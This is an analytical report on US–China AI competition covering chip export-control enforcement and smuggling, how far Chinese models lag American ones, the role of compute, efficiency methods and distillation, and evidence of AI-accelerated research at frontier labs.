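The government was also slow to act on its own suspicions. According to press reports summarised by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials, and put off restricting Megaspeed for months. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, after the press revealed personal ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive. A few days later, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's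 founder.

Simple checks might have caught some large cases earlier. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok company reportedly received servers that would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

### What stricter enforcement might achieve

Rhodium Group modelled two American policies. In the transactional one, President Trump makes deals with China, and Chinese companies may rent compute from the big American cloud companies. In the strict one, the United States enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licences for H200 chips. The ratios below compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms.

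| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium projects that strict enforcement would double the ratio of US to Chinese compute in 2027, from six to twelve. China would have to lose half its expected compute, which is consistent with Grunewald's estimate of how much is smuggled or rented. But a crackdown can't remove smuggled chips that are already running in China, and on ChinaTalk's figures for the end of 2025, ending all foreign rental would have raised the ratio only from about five to eight. Doubling the ratio would therefore also require the United States to stop most new smuggling quickly.

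The 2030 ratios of American to Chinese compute depend heavily on Chinese production. If American compute in 2030 is 100 units in every case, China has 20 units under the transactional policy if its production grows slowly and 33 if it grows fast. Under the strict policy, it has 6 or 20. Strict enforcement therefore reduces China's compute by about 14 units at either growth rate, and fast growth adds about the same amount under either policy.

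This matters because Rhodium treats Chinese production as independent of American policy. If strict enforcement caused production to grow fast, China would have 20 units under the strict policy, the same as under the transactional policy with slow growth. The controls would then have gained the United States nothing by 2030, although they would have held China back in earlier years.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between the two policies, because rivalries in the White House and fear of Chinese retaliation will keep Washington from committing to either.

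### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

In an April 2025 submission on the diffusion rule, Anthropic argued that American dominance in AI depends on keeping the advantage in compute. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others reply that tighter controls push China to make its own chips sooner, while sales would keep it dependent on American chips and give Washington leverage. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, so it has money at stake, as Anthropic does.

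Events since 2025 have weakened the leverage argument. Washington reopened sales of the H20 and then of the much better H200, and Beijing held back purchases while continuing to support Chinese chipmakers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that H200 sales help Chinese developers train frontier models in the short term but don't appear to have changed China's push to make its own chips.

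Dependence on American chips gives Washington power only if Washington might cut off the supply, and that possibility gives Beijing a good reason to avoid becoming dependent. Epoch AI estimates that China is already 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain.

Chinese companies have wanted American chips more than their government has. They have paid large premiums for smuggled ones and rented others in Malaysia, so Huang is right that many still depend on Nvidia. But that dependence has lasted through four years of controls, and it hasn't stopped Beijing from pursuing self-reliance.

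The claim that controls speed up Chinese production is harder to dismiss. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first American rule on AI chips. But the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Huawei's growing AI chip sales give it money and experience, and its customers now have a reason to improve the software for its chips.

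For now, more demand can do little to raise Chinese chipmakers' output, because memory supply and foundry capacity already limit it. If Nvidia could sell freely in China, Huawei would probably still sell most of what it can make. American controls on memory and chipmaking equipment also hold back Chinese production directly, so the United States could keep those controls while loosening its limits on finished chips. This would give Chinese developers a large amount of compute immediately in the hope of weakening Huawei later.

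Supporters of the controls also have to show that the controls produced America's large lead, because American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. By the AI Futures Project's rough figures, described earlier, spending alone gives the United States a fourfold advantage, which the controls raise to 6.4 times. This may understate the controls' effect, since Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought chips freely.

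Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining narrower restrictions with steady investment in American innovation. This fits the evidence on production. Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's that effective controls would keep China short of chips for at least the next few years, but the outcome by 2030 depends much more on whether China can solve its memory and lithography problems.

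The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Rhodium traces the whole dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and its allies expect this to give the leader a decisive advantage soon. If so, a few years of Chinese chip shortage could matter more than anything Huawei achieves in the 2030s. Huang sees it as another step in AI's normal development. If he is right, the United States would be giving up Chinese revenue for a lead that might not last.

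## How far Chinese models lag and how much of it compute explains

Chinese developers have far less compute than their American rivals, but most estimates from 2026 put their best models only one to eight months behind. If compute determines capability, the size of the shortage should roughly predict how far behind the models are.

### Seven months on average

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. American developers built every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

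Not all models are tested on the same benchmarks, so a simple average of scores would favour those tested on easy ones. Epoch AI instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, choosing the values that best predict the actual scores.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, uses a similar method. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models that were only two months old. Some of CAISI's scores help explain the difference:

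| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (public) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Abstract reasoning (not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek's model did much worse on the tests whose questions developers couldn't easily have seen. The company may have trained it towards the public tests, deliberately or by accident. But the non-public tests also cover different skills, and several models score close to 100% on the public ones, which leaves less room there for a gap to show.

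An eight-month lag can make a large practical difference. By CAISI's estimate, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

CAISI isn't neutral, because its work is part of a government effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", as its parent agency, NIST, puts it. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

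### Gaps in per cent

Some sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reported a 2.7% gap in user ratings, which come from people choosing the better of two answers. The percentage means little by itself because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the top model has a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and users would prefer the top model about 56% of the time.

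That is a weak preference, but user votes don't distinguish models very well. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), voters also preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Both models can answer most everyday questions, so many votes probably depend on style.

*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, reported that it was around 3% by October. Chinese models clearly improved that year, but a gap in test scores also shrinks when the leader approaches the maximum score, even if the follower is still just as many months behind.

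### Kimi K3

In July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In the results Moonshot published on 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12.

A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, noted that 24 of the 35 tests covered images or agent tasks and that none covered cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. The analyst then estimated the lag on two broader indexes:

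- On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of this index.
- On the ECI, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Its preliminary score fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March.

On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, Kimi K3 scored lower than an OpenAI model from December 2025. So it was near the frontier in the kinds of work Chinese developers had concentrated on, and further behind in others.

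In December 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to calculate that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI had used the ECI to find an average lag of four months for open-weight models in the first part of 2026. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures approximate the Chinese lag.

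| Chinese or open-weight models | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023–25 | ECI | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Best open-weight models, early 2026 | ECI | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 3 |

### Release dates and unreleased models

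The date of a measurement matters too. A developer's best model stays the same between releases while the frontier keeps moving. Suppose a developer is three months behind on the day of each release and releases a model every six months. Just before the next release it is nine months behind, and its average lag is six months. An estimate made in the week of a big Chinese release, like those for Kimi K3, will therefore look better than the average. (The lag for China as a whole varies less, because several developers take turns.)

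All the figures in the table measure how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. China may take longer than that to reach today's American level. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on the ECI and estimated that Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The range for this lag is about nine to 14 months.

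Published tests also leave out models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview about six weeks before the company announced it, and most customers couldn't use it even then. If American developers hold back their best models for longer than Chinese developers do, the true lag is larger than the lag shown in the table.

### The lag that a chip shortage predicts

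A simple formula connects a shortage of compute to a lag. Suppose the leader's effective compute (chips and better methods combined) grows by a factor *g* every year and the follower has *R* times less than the leader. The follower then has what the leader had *t* years ago, where *g* multiplied by itself *t* times equals *R*. Solving for *t* gives:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

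With an assumed growth of 15-fold a year, a tenfold shortage predicts a lag of about 10 months:

ln(10) ÷ ln(15) = 2.30 ÷ 2.71 = 0.85 years

The formula also works in reverse. A lag of seven months implies a shortage of about fivefold, because 15^(7/12) ≈ 4.9.

The growth rate of 15 would fit a fivefold yearly increase in training compute and a threefold gain from better methods. Epoch AI's more recent best guess for better methods, described earlier, is tenfold a year. Combined with the same fivefold increase in compute, that makes effective compute grow 50-fold a year. The predicted lags then become shorter:

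| Measure of the shortage | Ratio | Lag at 15-fold growth | Lag at 50-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American and Chinese developers (Parrack's estimate) | 3.5 | 6 months | 4 months |
| Compute in the US and compute available to Chinese firms | 5 | 7 months | 5 months |
| Training compute of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 | 12 months | 8 months |

Most of these predictions are close to the measured lags, so a shortage of compute could explain the whole gap. But this is a weak test, because both inputs to the formula can vary so much that it would fit almost any lag researchers were likely to find. Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly gain from better methods, for example, ranges from twofold to fiftyfold, and across that range the formula predicts a lag of anywhere from five to 12 months for a tenfold shortage.

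The third row allows a closer check because it compares two particular models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on the ECI, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed about seven months earlier. At 15-fold growth, the formula predicts a lag of 12 months. To shorten that to seven months, Moonshot would have needed to get about three times as much out of each operation as OpenAI did.

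The result depends heavily on which American model is used for the comparison. Training xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 119 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. With Grok 4, the formula would predict a lag of 21 months, even though Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5.

The formula assumes that:

- the ratio and the growth rate stay constant
- both sides have equally good methods and data at any given time
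- a new method helps small and large training runs equally, which the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt
- developers release their best models without delay

A shortage of compute causes a longer lag than the formula predicts if better methods help large training runs more than small ones, and a shorter lag if the follower can learn from the leader's models.

### Methods that save compute

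Chinese developers have worked hard on using less compute. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that they do this largely out of necessity, because Chinese start-ups are short of both chips and capital (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*).

The most obvious way to save compute is to use a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to about 36 trillion tokens of training data by the rule given earlier. Using all 235 billion parameters on the same data would have taken 11 times as much compute, though the resulting model would probably have been better.

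Attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it, also takes compute. A text of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion pairs to process. DeepSeek developed a version called sparse attention, in which the model picks the most relevant earlier tokens and ignores the rest. If it keeps 2,000 for each token, it fully processes only about 200 million pairs, though choosing them also takes some compute. Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's method, and Moonshot built a different design that handles up to a million tokens with much less memory.

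Developers can also store a model's parameters at lower precision, using fewer bits for each. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a developer needs 25 H100s for the 16-bit version and seven for the 4-bit version. This is especially useful in China, where high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run at 4 bits. Chan notes that extremely low precision can make a model worse.

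American developers can use all of these methods, and Chinese developers often publish theirs in detail. Epoch AI thinks this is why efficiency alone does little to close the gap. If a method makes both sides twice as efficient, a tenfold shortage of compute is still tenfold. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the side with less compute more than it helps the other.

Epoch AI doubts that inventing new methods meets this condition. Developers with more compute can test more ideas and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for cost of living.

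Copying published or rumoured methods helps the follower somewhat more. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But leaders also copy followers, and a follower who learns of a new method on the day it is released still needs several months to train a model with it.

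### What distillation adds

Distillation clearly helps the follower more, because the owner of the stronger model has already paid for the compute behind its answers.

Epoch AI looked for evidence of how much compute this saves. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on answers from its reasoning model R1, they gained a lot, but unevenly:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics test | Science test |
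|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97% | 72% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94% | 62% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 93% | 49% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 84% | 34% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's skill on the mathematics test but lost more than half of it on the science test, so anyone who looked only at the mathematics would greatly overestimate what distillation can transfer. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that, over a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but it doubts that this is enough to make up for a tenfold shortage.

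Distillation doesn't take much data. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The larger amount is about 0.3% of the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3-235B. But a developer still has to train a capable model on ordinary data first, and then usually let it learn by trial and error.

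American officials think distillation matters more than this suggests. A joint warning by NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls it "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. It names six companies and describes how they hide their requests behind resellers and shared accounts. Anthropic, which would gain from restrictions on distillation, told Washington in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap through distillation, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026).

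The scale of copying doesn't show how good Chinese models would be without it. The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models give a developer a good start in training a reasoning model, but argues that they aren't the main cause of Chinese progress. Chan agrees that distillation can't fully explain that progress, and points to original Chinese research that American experts recognise.

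Chinese developers' estimates are more informative. In October 2026, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that their lag would grow from three to six months to nine if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Distillation would then save them three to six months. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that equals a two- to fourfold increase in compute, close to Epoch AI's guess. The estimate was reported second-hand, and DeepSeek hasn't explained how its researchers arrived at it.

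Blocking distillation completely may be difficult. Kimi K3.1 Pro and a DeepSeek model released in October 2026 both benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a Reuters report carried in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Unless every American company with a strong model blocked distillation, Chinese developers could use whichever model was easiest to reach.

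### Chinese developers on their chip shortage

Leading Chinese developers blame compute for much of their lag. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute. He added that Chinese companies already used most of their compute to serve customers, while OpenAI and others put huge amounts into next-generation research. Speakers at the event estimated a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

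Lin's ratio is higher than most estimates for total compute, but it is easier to reconcile with them if he meant compute for research. At Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between leading developers, if the American developer used half its compute for research and the Chinese developer used a fifth, the American developer would have almost nine times as much compute for research (3.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 8.75). That is near the bottom of Lin's range. A hundredfold difference is hard to reconcile with any national estimate, though it could apply to the smallest Chinese developers.

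DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2026 that China was six to 18 months behind the United States, mainly because of limited compute rather than a lack of talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said at the January conference that the gap might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models.

Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent, was more hopeful. He thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, because China had come from behind in industries such as electric cars. Yao agreed that China needed better chips, but more chips wouldn't necessarily fix another weakness he described, which was that Chinese researchers were good at improving existing approaches but unwilling to take risks on new ones.

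These people know their own companies' limits better than outsiders do. They also have reasons to emphasise chips. Blaming a shortage for being behind is more comfortable than blaming poor research, and it helps them ask investors or the state for money. But saying the shortage hurts also gives Washington a reason to keep its export controls, which Chinese developers presumably don't want.

### Forecasts of a wider gap

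American restrictions on rented chips and on distillation began to affect Chinese release plans in November 2026. Z.ai had intended to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, that month. People quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that better American safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the model, and that the new chip rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign compute.

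Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to press reports cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news article. The article adds that the successor, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, The News International reports.

Doubling the time between releases would increase a developer's average lag, but by less than double. In the earlier example, the developer was three months behind on each release day and six months behind on average. If it released a model every year instead of every six months, its average lag would be nine months. The lag would grow further if the developer also had less compute for each model. The lag of Chinese models as a group would grow less if Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek released strong models in between.

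In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let the model match others three to four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai will have made up for part of the chip shortage through better engineering.

None of these forecasts comes near the upper end of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic estimates the United States could "lock in." At 15-fold annual growth, a 12-month lag requires a 15-fold shortage of effective compute, and a 24-month lag requires a 225-fold shortage. Rhodium Group's strictest scenario has American compute at 17 times China's in 2030. That ratio implies a lag of about 13 months at 15-fold growth and nine months at 50-fold growth. A two-year lead would therefore need a cause besides the compute gap, such as AI that speeds up the leader's research.

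### How strong the case for compute is

The shortage of compute probably sets Chinese developers back by several months. No developer outside the United States has led the ECI since 2023, the people who build Chinese models complain about chips more than anything else, and the lag is about as long as we would expect from a shortage of this size.

The share of the lag that comes from compute is much harder to estimate, because American developers have other advantages. They can pay researchers more, they started earlier on some important methods, and they don't depend on a rival's models for training data. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has also stayed fairly steady. But if neither has changed much, their history can't show whether one causes the other.

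American companies also show that having plenty of chips isn't enough to stay ahead of companies with fewer. Google owns almost five times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined, yet scaling01 found it behind the best Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. In Raschka's calculation, Amazon's best open-weight model was about six months behind the closed frontier, twice as far behind as Moonshot's. Neither comparison is entirely fair, since these companies use many of their chips for other purposes, and Amazon may not have put its full effort into that model.

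The success of distillation is consistent with the case for compute, because distillation makes a model cheaper for the follower only when the leader has already used the compute. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes the capabilities China develops with its own resources from those that depend on American chips or models. A lag of a few months reflects both. If Chinese developers lost access to American chips and models, they might fall further behind without becoming any worse at research.

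The November rule could provide the best evidence so far of how much of the lag compute explains, because it reduces compute while leaving Chinese talent and methods in place. If Moonshot slows down and developers with enough chips inside China don't, compute will be the likely reason. But the effect will be harder to isolate because American companies are tightening their defences against distillation at the same time, and Z.ai was already late before the rule took effect.

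## Whether a lead in compute grows or fades

A lead of a few months matters little if it never grows and rivals soon copy whatever the leader invents. But if AI does the research that produces better AI, the leading country's AI might improve faster than its rival's, and even a short lead could matter a great deal. Critics answer that countries gain more from using a technology widely than from having it first, and that wide use takes decades.

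### How a lead could compound

AI research needs people to think of ideas and chips to test them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula from economics that gives the two equal weight:

speed of progress in methods = constant × √(research labour × compute for experiments)

Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one. With equally good staff, the American developer would improve its methods 1.9 times as fast (√3.5). A Chinese developer with four times as much research talent could make up for that, since √4 = 2.

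The compounding argument is about what happens when AI takes over the research:

1. AI models do work that human researchers used to do.
2. A developer can then add research labour by running more copies of its models, which takes chips.
3. Labour and experiments now both depend on compute. The American developer has 3.5 times as much of each, so it improves its methods 3.5 times as fast.
4. Better methods produce better models, which do better research.

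According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes a possible third and final stage of AI progress in which human talent hardly matters and only compute limits the pace.

The formula leaves out two things that help the follower. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so the leader runs into the hard ones sooner. The follower can also copy the leader's methods, for example by hiring its researchers. The AI Futures Project thinks this copying is why the big AI companies in both countries are within about a year of each other.

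### If research talent grew a thousandfold

The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI increases the pool of research talent 1,000-fold and every AI worker is as good as the best human researchers. In its model, progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra's formula gives a similar speedup of about 32-fold (√1,000).

A two- to fourfold advantage in human talent could help China considerably until AI does most of the research. In Cotra's formula, such an advantage makes progress 1.4 to 2 times as fast, about as much as the American developer gains from its extra chips. The AI Futures Project concludes that it would make little difference, which is true compared with a thousandfold increase.

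OpenAI's researchers also seem to value compute somewhat more than they value colleagues. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, in a survey about a hypothetical trade-off, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep the best coding agents. If those two losses are equally harmful, compute should have about 1.4 times the weight of labour in the formula.

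Compute also limits how quickly the leader can pull away. AI may speed up software research, but chip factories take years to build. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that once the two companies use most of those chips, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make more.

### Evidence that AI research has sped up

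The best outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic gave METR access to staff and internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

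Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace.

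If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Epoch AI's growth rates are fivefold a year for training compute and tenfold for better methods. At those rates, methods would have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace without extra chips. Cotra's formula squares that figure, so researchers would have to do about seven times as much work. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't contribute to the report, estimates the required increase at four to nine times at first and perhaps ten by now, because ideas get harder to find.

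Others disagree about how much faster researchers must work to double progress. Most of these figures come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

| Source | Speed-up of researchers needed |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about 5-fold |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood reads it | about 8-fold |
| Cotra | about 10-fold |
| Anthropic, when it observed a 4-fold gain | about 40-fold |

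Cotra writes that Anthropic's staff now informally report a 12-fold gain. That would be enough to double progress by every estimate except Anthropic's own, which is 40-fold. If Anthropic's estimate was right, something other than AI, such as extra compute, must explain much of the acceleration.

The OpenAI survey also makes a tenfold gain look doubtful, at least for OpenAI. If agents let each person do ten people's work, a team should be willing to give up far more than 40% of its staff to keep the agents. But people may answer carelessly when asked a hypothetical question about losing colleagues, and the two companies may differ.

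### How much research the models do

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives three measures of AI development inside the company. One sorts research tasks into six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. No work reached full autonomy.

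Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, one Claude model studied how staff carried them out, and another Claude model assigned the ratings, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates the share of tasks that agents finish without human help. EconoTimes gives these figures:

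| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not come entirely from better models.

None of this directly measures the pace of progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would take 74% as long, so it would go only 1.35 times as fast. In practice, models also help with most of the remaining work, but the tasks that are hardest to automate increasingly limit how fast research goes. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), makes this point and calls compute "another gating factor". It also found that agents did very little high-level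 planning, and that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Better measurements may be hard to get. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR report, found that abilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

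### Whether China would speed up too

Faster American research widens the gap only if Chinese research doesn't speed up by as much. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year in both countries and China begins with a fivefold shortage. American progress then doubles in speed, to 225-fold a year (15²). A year later, the gap depends on when China's progress doubles as well:

| Chinese progress doubles | American advantage in effective compute | Time since the US was at China's level |
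|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 5-fold | 4 months |
| Six months later | 19-fold | 7 months |
| Not within the year | 75-fold | 10 months |

The lag starts at seven months and barely changes in the second case, even though the American advantage in effective compute almost quadruples. In the third case, the lag grows by only three months, but China would need another 19 months at its old pace to reach the current American level. Comparing the two countries by their lag in months, as is usual, could therefore hide a rapidly growing gap.

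To speed up, Chinese developers need models that are good enough to do research and chips to run them. They may have the models soon, since theirs are only months behind. The chips are a bigger problem. AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A developer with 3.5 times less compute would need 42% of its research compute to run as many agents. Its remaining research compute would be less than a fifth of Anthropic's.

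The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents also grew about fourfold between mid-August and October, to $2,400 at the prices customers pay.

Stealing a model could save China the cost of developing it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that China could probably steal the method for training an AI system good enough to replace human researchers, and maybe the finished model too. Chinese developers would then have AI researchers as good as the American ones for a while, but too few chips to run as many.

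So far, public tests don't show China falling further behind. Kimi K3's lag on Epoch AI's index in July 2026 was shorter than the average for 2023–25. Chinese developers may have sped up too, or much of the American acceleration may be in models that the public can't use.

### The case that adoption matters more

Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first is what matters. In his view, a general-purpose technology changes a country's power only after businesses and armed forces have reorganised around it. He writes in ChinAI that electricity's slow effect on armies came mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than new weapons.

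Ding sees the same need for reorganisation in an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output. Their main job became designing the AI agents' working environment and building feedback loops to monitor the agents. Ding argues that a whole economy or army would need much longer to make such changes.

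Anthropic bases its forecast of "weeks, not years" for armies on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding replies that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there. A drone unit under fire also has stronger reasons to change quickly than a peacetime army.

Ding expects China to be slow to adopt AI, because Chinese businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing, so his argument doesn't mean that China would win. If he is right, Anthropic is wrong to fear that China would overtake the United States in adoption once Chinese models were nearly as good. The American advantage would then come partly from businesses that adopt new technology faster, and export controls on chips would do little to protect it.

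### How fast AI is spreading

AI could spread faster than electricity did. Customers can use a new model over the internet as soon as a company releases it, without rewiring a factory, and they can use the model itself to help integrate it into their business.

OpenAI is an extreme example. For the first few months after it released Codex, its agent for coding and other work, its employees still used ChatGPT for most of their work with AI. By June 2026, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the text and code that AI tools produced for them, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). But these employees build the product, pay nothing for it and can ask its designers for help.

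Anthropic found that people used Claude for more than 3,000 kinds of work task, but ten of those tasks, mostly related to coding, made up 24% of conversations. Use also remained very uneven between countries.

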